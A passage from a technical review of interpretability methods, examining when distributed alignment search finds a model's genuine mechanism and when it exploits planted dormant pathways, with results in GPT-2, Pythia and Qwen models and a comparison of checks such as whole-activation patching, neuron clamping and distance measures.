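| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 62–69% | 0.2–7% |
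| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 72–76% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 67–72% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 30–38% | 47–76% |

On gender, between 81% and 100% of the successful patches got most of their lead from the planted pathways. In GPT-2 small, the patches succeeded on about nine in ten held-out pairs, so a researcher looking only at interchange intervention accuracy would have been confident in the direction. On agreement, the share ranged from almost zero to three quarters. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 small to a strong natural signal for agreement, which presumably left DAS less to gain from the pathways.

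These shares use the looser label, so some of the successes would have given the same answer with the pathways off. They also depend on the strength of the planted pathways. Liu and Chen tried only one strength, at which an overshoot of one standard deviation changes the logit difference by 3. The experiment shows that DAS training doesn't avoid a dormant pathway when one is easy to use, but it can't show how often a trained model contains one. DAS used the in-range pathways less, for 6% to 25% of its gender successes and 7% to 38% of its agreement successes.

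The pathways could matter even when DAS was trained without them. When Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had found in the unmodified models and stretched the patches, 31% to 77% of the resulting gender successes were pathway-dominated. This happened because the stretched patches went far enough to pass some of the thresholds, not because DAS had learned to exploit the pathways. That is a reason for caution whenever a researcher strengthens a patch to get a clearer effect.

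### DAS barred from the genuine subspace

DAS should fail if it can't use the real signal. Liu and Chen tested this with what they call restricted DAS. They removed the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural activations at the patched site vary most, then let DAS search only what was left. Running the same search without planted pathways shows how much of the real signal the restriction failed to remove.

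| Task and model | Success rate, no planted pathways | Success rate, unit-visible pathways | Pathway-dominated share of those successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GPT-2 small | 1.3% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Gender, Pythia-1.4B | 0.8% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Gender, Pythia-6.9B | 1.1% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Gender, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 8–10% | nearly 100% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.5% | 2–3% | 45–80% |
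| Agreement, Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 16–24% | 20–25% |
| Agreement, Pythia-6.9B | 8.5% | 22–24% | 50–51% |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 8–10% | nearly 100% |

On gender, restricted DAS almost never succeeded until the dormant pathways were planted, and then nearly all of its successes used them. This is the study's clearest evidence that DAS can return a subspace when the information it is meant to find is missing. The Qwen2.5-7B figures come from only a few configurations because restricted DAS never succeeded in most configurations.

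The restriction worked less well for agreement in the Pythia models, where at least half of the successes did not depend mainly on the pathways. Some of the genuine signal was probably outside the 32 directions that Liu and Chen removed. A success by restricted DAS therefore does not by itself indicate a dormant pathway.

### A penalty for unnatural activity after the patch

Since HPC detects pathways by looking at later layers, Liu and Chen tried training DAS to keep those layers natural. They added a penalty to the usual objective:

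loss = L_DAS + λD

D is the average distance of the later MLP activations from the subspace that natural activations occupy when the model gives the intended answer, relative to the size of the activations. λ is 5. The counterfactual latent loss instead compares the patched activation itself with a natural one.

They tried the penalty only in GPT-2 small, with a patch in layer 2 and pathways in layer 4. Each cell for the gender task gives the success rate, then the share of those successes that were pathway-dominated.

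| Pathway family | DAS | DAS with penalty | Restricted DAS | Restricted DAS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98%, 98.5% | 87%, 4.5% | 52.5%, 100% | 41%, 100% |
| Hijack | 94%, 100% | 88%, 4.7% | 66%, 100% | 17%, 100% |
| Distributed | 96%, 100% | 89%, 4.5% | 34.5%, 100% | 30%, 92.3% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share from nearly all to under 5% and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. A direction that used the model's own mechanism therefore existed, but DAS hadn't found it with the usual objective.

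With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but almost all of its remaining successes still relied on the pathways. Because the search couldn't reach the genuine signal, it could presumably reduce its loss more by producing the right answer than by keeping the later layers natural. A larger λ might change the balance, but Liu and Chen didn't test this. They advise against trusting a success in a restricted subspace, even with the penalty.

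The experiment also can't show whether the penalty works against in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS, which has no penalty, didn't rely on them in these runs.

### The same test in unmodified models

With a working detector, Liu and Chen could look for dormant pathways that nobody had planted. They ran standard HPC on the original four models and added the name task described earlier for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if HPC was above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural lead.

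Such cases were rare across roughly 52,000 successful interventions. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, their share never exceeded 0.8% in any model or task, and it was zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

Restricted DAS was a harder test, because it looks for unusual routes. It seldom succeeded with 32 directions removed, so Liu and Chen also ran it after removing only one or four, along with the original DAS direction. In Pythia-6.9B with one removed, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases on average, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the genuine signal covers more than a few directions, and cite Wu and colleagues in support.

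Qwen2.5-7B was different:

| Task in Qwen2.5-7B | Successes with HPC above 1, one direction removed | Four directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 49 of 154 | 47 of 155 |
| Gender | 10 of 71 | 8 of 69 |
| Order of names | 0 of 206 | 0 of 140 |

About 30% of the agreement successes were suspicious, and some had an HPC of about 6. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20. Full patches and mean-difference patches at that position produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The strict version of HPC flagged none of the suspicious cases, so they involved neurons that are often active but that the patch pushed outside their usual ranges. About two thirds of the cases had an HPC above 1 even with a version of HPC that first projects activations onto the natural subspace for the answer, and about half did with the local projection.

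Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no pathway to switch off for comparison. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of agreement pairs, so the suspicious successes make up about 2% of its attempts. The neurons may also have been in a state the model can reach on its own. The natural ranges come from the same short, formulaic prompts as the patches, and a value outside those ranges might be ordinary in other kinds of text.

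### What a low count can support

To find out what this test would miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. The test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

The zero for Pythia-6.9B is therefore good evidence against reliance on strong, unit-visible pathways, at least for these prompts and patches. It is almost no evidence against reliance on in-range pathways, because the threshold flagged only 0.3% of the in-range cases in that model on gender and none on agreement. If all 1,621 restricted-DAS successes on those two tasks had used in-range pathways, the test would have flagged only about two of them.

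A good AUROC doesn't solve this problem. For in-range pathways in GPT-2 small on agreement, standard HPC had an AUROC of 0.94, yet only 1.5% of the wrong-mechanism successes had an HPC above 1. The test ranked them well, but an unmodified model has no labelled cases from which to set a lower threshold. Weak pathways could go undetected for the same reason. If the natural lead is typically 4 and a pathway turns a deficit of 0.5 into a lead of 0.5, removing it gives an HPC of only 0.25, even though the answer depended on it.

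The low rate that Liu and Chen found is also roughly consistent with the argument by Makelov and colleagues that misleading subspaces are common. That argument concerns the hidden layers of MLPs, while Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems.

### Routes through attention

HPC clamps only MLP neurons, and only at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. One example may be the pathway through GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP, which affects the name mover heads' attention. HPC would clamp the MLP neurons after that layer, but not the layer's own output or the heads' attention.

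Tanyel and Ayvaz found evidence of such routes in unmodified models. DAS often changed the output where replacing the entire activation had no significant effect. These effects were mostly small and largely disappeared when the researchers froze the later attention patterns. Freezing attention left 90% of the effect of whole-activation patches intact, so the two kinds of patch worked differently.

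The way attention weights are computed may explain how this can happen. A head uses exponentials to turn its scores for the positions into weights that add up to 1. If a position has a small weight α, its score must rise by about log(1/α) before its weight becomes large. For a weight of 1%, that is a rise of about 4.6. Replacing the whole activation may not raise the score enough, while patching along a direction that was trained with DAS to have a large effect may. This shift in attention doesn't require any MLP neuron to leave its natural range.

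### Clamping can change what later layers do

HPC also assumes that clamping removes a contribution and leaves the rest of the computation comparable, but this isn't always true of language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this self-repair as imperfect and noisy. If later layers restore part of the lead after clamping, HPC will be too low. Liu and Chen warn that HPC could also be too high, which matters most for the suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B.

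Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair doesn't involve components switching on. They varied the strength of a signal gradually in four models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. For 68 of 81 components the relation was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A negative γ means that the component normally works against the signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. On this account, what looks like a repair is a counterweight easing off. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 such counterweights.

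The same could happen with HPC. If a later component normally counteracts the activity that the clamp removes, it will do so less after the clamp, and the measured loss will be smaller than the activity's direct contribution. But Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the straight-line relationship only for signals between normal and fully reversed, and the response levelled off beyond that. HPC deals with activity outside the natural range, so their formula can't be used to correct it.

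Clamping many neurons at once raises a related problem, because their effects don't simply add up. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of patching a component can include an interaction with the rest of the model, and that a larger change in the component allows a larger interaction. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced the logit difference on the name task by less than replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. A small loss after clamping every neuron could likewise result from larger effects that offset each other.

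### How stable the results are

Liu and Chen ran the three larger models with three random seeds each, and the main conclusions held for all of them. They ran the main GPT-2 experiments with one seed, though two more seeds on a smaller set of configurations gave similar results for gender. In the two largest models they analysed only every second MLP layer after the patch, so they may have missed some activity outside the natural ranges.

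The results for a single configuration can vary much more. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, with the same code and seed, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 successes to 66 out of 853. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for standard HPC and from 0.72 to 0.51 for Grant and colleagues' procedure. Liu and Chen attribute this to small numerical differences that lead DAS to different directions. Averages over many configurations are therefore more trustworthy than any one result, and a researcher who trains DAS once may get a direction that another machine would not reproduce.

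## Checks on a subspace found by patching

In models without planted pathways, researchers have to rely on indirect checks, each of which tests something narrower than whether the model uses the subspace. In the table, "wrongly rejects" means that a check counts against a subspace the model does use, and "wrongly accepts" means that it passes a subspace that works through a dormant pathway.

| Check | Question it answers | What it assumes | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
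|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the null-space part | Does the effect depend on variation that the next matrix discards? | One known linear reader, and a remaining vector rescaled to length 1 | A real signal that another signal in the layer cancels | A misleading direction that overlaps a genuine signal in the same component |
| Patching the whole component | Does the component pass on the difference between source and base? | Source and base differ only in the feature | A real signal that something else in the component offsets | A misleading direction in a component that does carry the feature |
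| Searching at a bottleneck | Must the signal pass through this place? | No route around it through other token positions | Nothing, since this is a choice of where to search | A dormant pathway inside the bottleneck |
| Testing on new inputs and templates | Does the effect depend on particular training examples? | The model handles the new prompts in the same way | A direction that the model uses only for the original kind of prompt | A dormant pathway driven by variation that follows the feature everywhere |
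| Tracing writers and readers | Do known components write the feature along the direction, and do others read it? | A largely known circuit | A direction whose writers or readers are outside that circuit | A mixed direction, with one part written and another part read |
| Repeating with random weights | Would the search succeed here if the layer had learned nothing? | A random layer with outputs of realistic size | A layer with a real role, if the random one succeeds too | A dormant pathway that only the trained weights provide |
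| Measuring distance from natural activations | Is the patched activation unusual? | Unusual activations indicate a wrong mechanism | A genuine patch that makes a large or harmless change | A small push that switches on a dormant pathway |
| Clamping later neurons | Does the answer need later neurons to leave their natural ranges? | Representative ranges, and no compensation by later layers | A direction that causes values ordinary in other kinds of text | Unusual combinations of ordinary values, and routes through attention |

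Passing several checks can be no better than passing one. The diagonal direction in the three-unit network passes the null-space check, matches the effect of replacing the whole hidden layer, works on every new input and sits at a perfect bottleneck. Three of those four checks give the wrong result, all because the dormant unit and the signal-carrying unit share a component.

### Whole-activation patching as a yardstick

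Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned subspace with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training, so it can only transfer what the network itself computed there. Their check needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts:

1. Measure how far the output moves when the whole activation is replaced. Also measure how much this replacement adds when one other part of the sentence is patched too, and use the larger figure as the reference.
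2. Divide the effect of the learned direction by the reference. Don't treat anything above 1 as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned direction has an effect, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with later attention patterns frozen, to see whether its effect runs through attention.

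One example is a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which Qwen2.5-0.5B continues with "great" or "terrible". An effect of 1 equals the change from replacing the entire prompt.

| Place patched | DAS direction | Whole-activation reference | DAS direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
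| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last word, after the final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the whole layer 10 activation carries about a tenth of the effect. The DAS result alone would suggest that most of the sentiment passes through that layer, but most of what DAS adds comes from changed attention.

In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where the reference was not clearly above zero. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the reference at 4,300 of them, with a median of 0.04. An effect alone is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a place.

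The training objective accounts for much of the excess. After the final layer, DAS trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding more confident answers, had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz penalized the squared distance from the full effect, DAS was typically within 3% of it. They also tried an objective from Bao and colleagues that matches the source run's whole next-token distribution. It gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 after the final layer, but inside the network it still produced effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 places.

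A wrong direction can have a ratio near 1. The diagonal direction in the three-unit network, for example, has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The ratio can also exceed 1 for a direction supported by good evidence, such as the residual direction in GPT-2 small, whose FLDD is 1.14 times that of the whole residual stream.

The comparison is also unreliable when the source and base differ in attributes that the patch should not change. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, includes pairs where a patch should change one attribute and preserve the others. Replacing the whole activation overwrites every attribute it contains, so it fails on these pairs even if the activation contains the target attribute.

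### Choosing readers for the residual stream

The null-space check is harder to apply to the residual stream, which many components read. The next MLP alone rules out a useful null space. Its input matrix has 3,072 rows for 768 dimensions and full rank, so a change in any direction changes the matrix's output. The only exception is a uniform shift of all 768 numbers, which layer normalization removes.

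A researcher therefore has to choose which readers count. Makelov and colleagues chose the query matrices of three name mover heads, each of which reads 64 dimensions. The number of heads determines how demanding the check is, because with k heads a random direction keeps about

√(64k/768)

of its length when the unread part is removed. For three heads this is 0.5, so the 0.91 that Makelov and colleagues found for the residual direction is informative. For ten heads, a random direction would keep 0.91 as well. Twelve heads, the number in a single layer, can cover the whole stream, and then the check removes nothing and accepts every direction.

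Choosing the three name movers assumes that earlier work had found the main components that read from the residual stream, and that what matters is how they read it through their queries. If the model used a direction through some other component, the check would discard the part that mattered and reject a good direction.

The choice can also make the check too lenient. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so on a given prompt only one direction in the query determines which name the head attends to more. The other 63 dimensions it reads have no effect on this. A misleading direction could combine variation in those dimensions with a dormant component along the relevant one, and the check would accept it. Comparing the residual direction with the gradient of the attention scores is stricter, because the gradient picks out the relevant direction.

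If nobody has traced a model's circuit, there is no obvious list of readers to start from. Tracing which components write to a direction has the same limitation. The researcher also has to check that a component's natural output along the direction changes what the reader receives. In the parasite example, the mixed direction varies with the subject's gender and later layers read it, but they read only the part that controls verb number, so establishing writing and reading separately is not enough.

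### What benchmarks and DAS studies report

Benchmarks usually include whole-activation patching already, but only as another method to compare. CausalGym, for example, ranks methods on 29 linguistic tasks by how far their patches shift the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the median DAS score there is two to three times that of whole-activation patching, depending on the model. Ranking methods this way favours DAS because its training rewards the largest effect.

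CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. After this correction, the median DAS score exceeded that of whole-activation patching at only two of nine model sizes. The control is useful, but it adjusts the score for a whole task and can't identify the places where the network carries no signal.

Individual results can look more impressive than they are. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a one-dimensional DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% where patching the whole activation scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code from three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval includes 100%, so the direction wasn't reliably better than the whole activation.

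Studies that apply DAS commonly test on held-out data, which guards against memorized examples but doesn't rule out a push that works for every example. On unseen templates for the name task, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the full effect in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. On RAVEL's test prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently from the training ones, so testing on such sentences is more informative than changing only the names.

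It is sensible to choose the token position by full patching, as in the study of figurative language, and to test on new problems, as in the study of four-digit arithmetic. But neither precaution would reveal a dormant pathway at the chosen position.

### The distance check in reward-lens

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of its tools is meant to apply the distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence from Grant and colleagues. It fits a mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to a component's natural activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

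D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ))

The distance D is the number of standard deviations between an activation and the mean, allowing for correlations. The tool labels an activation divergent if D is above 2. It labels the divergence pernicious if the patch changes the reward by at least 10% of the original gap between the two answers, and harmless if the change is smaller.

A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number but not for a long vector. Averaged over the activations that μ and Σ describe, D² equals the number of dimensions d, whatever the shape of the distribution:

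E[D²] = trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d

One model that Nadaf tested has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. In a Gaussian with that many dimensions, an ordinary draw is about √4,096 = 64 from the mean, give or take 0.7, so a reasonable cutoff would be around 65. With a cutoff of 2, the tool would flag about 5% of ordinary draws in one dimension, 95% in ten and practically all in 4,096. Nadaf does not describe any rescaling for dimension.

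Another problem is that the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse unless the researcher has more activations than dimensions, and Nadaf's experiments used only about 1,390 answers per model.

If nearly every activation counts as divergent, the label depends only on the size of the effect, so every patch with a large effect is labeled pernicious. In Nadaf's experiment on one pair of answers, replacing the output of the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.3, while the average gap for that kind of pair was 6.4. The tool also reports a reliability score, the share of components without pernicious divergence, and warns the user if it falls below 0.7. With 64 components, 20 with large effects would be enough to trigger the warning.

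A better threshold wouldn't fix the tool for its main use. *reward-lens* normally replaces a component's whole output with one from another answer. That output comes from a real run, so it should look natural by itself, and anything unusual arises when later layers combine it with the rest of the activations. The distance is more relevant when a researcher replaces the output with zeros. Nadaf reports no experiment that uses the tool.

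Liu and Chen avoided most of these difficulties by computing the distance mainly in 200 dimensions and ranking patches by it, without a fixed cutoff. Even so, the distance's AUROC for wrong-mechanism successes ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and in Qwen2.5-7B it never exceeded 0.50.

### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Some methods try to make the intervention more natural instead of measuring how unusual an activation is. Most of them come from work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Natural activations often lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off that surface.

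*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering in coordinates along the manifold, so that each intermediate activation stays on it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from data with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs activations. According to Liu and Chen, Luo and colleagues train a diffusion model on activations and use it to project steered activations back onto the learned manifold.

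*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares straight and curved paths for steering a model's belief about the mean of a distribution. The straight path pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while a curve fitted through the model's natural activations kept them much closer.

They are less useful for deciding whether a DAS direction is genuine. In the three-unit network, all natural activations lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). After a patch from 5 into 1, moving the activation to the nearest point on that line gives:

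| Patched direction | Before projection | Output | After projection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Natural variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The projection switches off the dormant unit, but it also weakens the genuine patch along h₃. Only the patch that changes everything the input normally changes keeps its full effect. Keeping an intervention on the manifold therefore makes it more like whole-activation patching and less informative about which part of the activation matters.

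In larger models, projection at the patched layer has the same limitation as distance. If a patch succeeds through the wrong mechanism but produces activations already close to natural ones, projection might hardly change them. Checking that the model's outputs look natural doesn't help either, because a dormant pathway can produce an ordinary answer.

### Which checks a claim needs

If the claim is only that a subspace can control the model's behaviour, a dormant pathway doesn't undermine it. Wu and colleagues measure control with interchange intervention accuracy, which is suitable as long as the test inputs are new. The researcher should also test the intervention in varied contexts, to catch side effects that don't appear with the original prompts, and report how large the intervention is.

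In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of an intervention that controls a model's answer but provides little evidence about the normal mechanism. In two settings, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, replacing the activation at one layer with the natural activation for the desired answer had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Steering vectors at that layer had 54% and 82% of that effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. When scaled to the natural size, they had about as little effect as the replacement.

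Control may still be the wrong standard if the aim is to remove a behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a trained edit could suppress a behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the usual route in place. They haven't tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to examine the mechanism before relying on such an edit.

Researchers can test whether a subspace carries information without patching it. They have to show that natural activations along it predict the feature on new inputs, and that the predictor does worse with arbitrary labels. This is a modest claim, because a subspace can carry information that doesn't affect the output. For example, the null-space part of the MLP direction in GPT-2 small carries the order of the names but can't affect the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar finding by Konrad and colleagues, who could read a text's moral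 framing from a model's activations even though the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

The researcher also needs a random-weights control to claim that the layer *learned* to represent the feature, since the layer may simply inherit the information from the residual stream.

To claim that the model uses the subspace, a researcher needs evidence that the same variation both occurs naturally and changes the output. In an MLP, removing the null-space part and patching the whole layer are good first checks because both take little compute. In the residual stream, the researcher needs the whole-activation comparison and some evidence about which components write to and read from the subspace. The researcher can then clamp later neurons and, separately, freeze attention to test whether the effect takes an unusual route after the patched layer.

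Held-out testing couldn't distinguish between the two DAS directions in GPT-2 small. The easier checks alone gave evidence against the MLP direction, but the case for the residual direction also depended on knowing which heads write to it on ordinary prompts. That evidence is the hardest to obtain in a new model, and the easier checks don't replace it.
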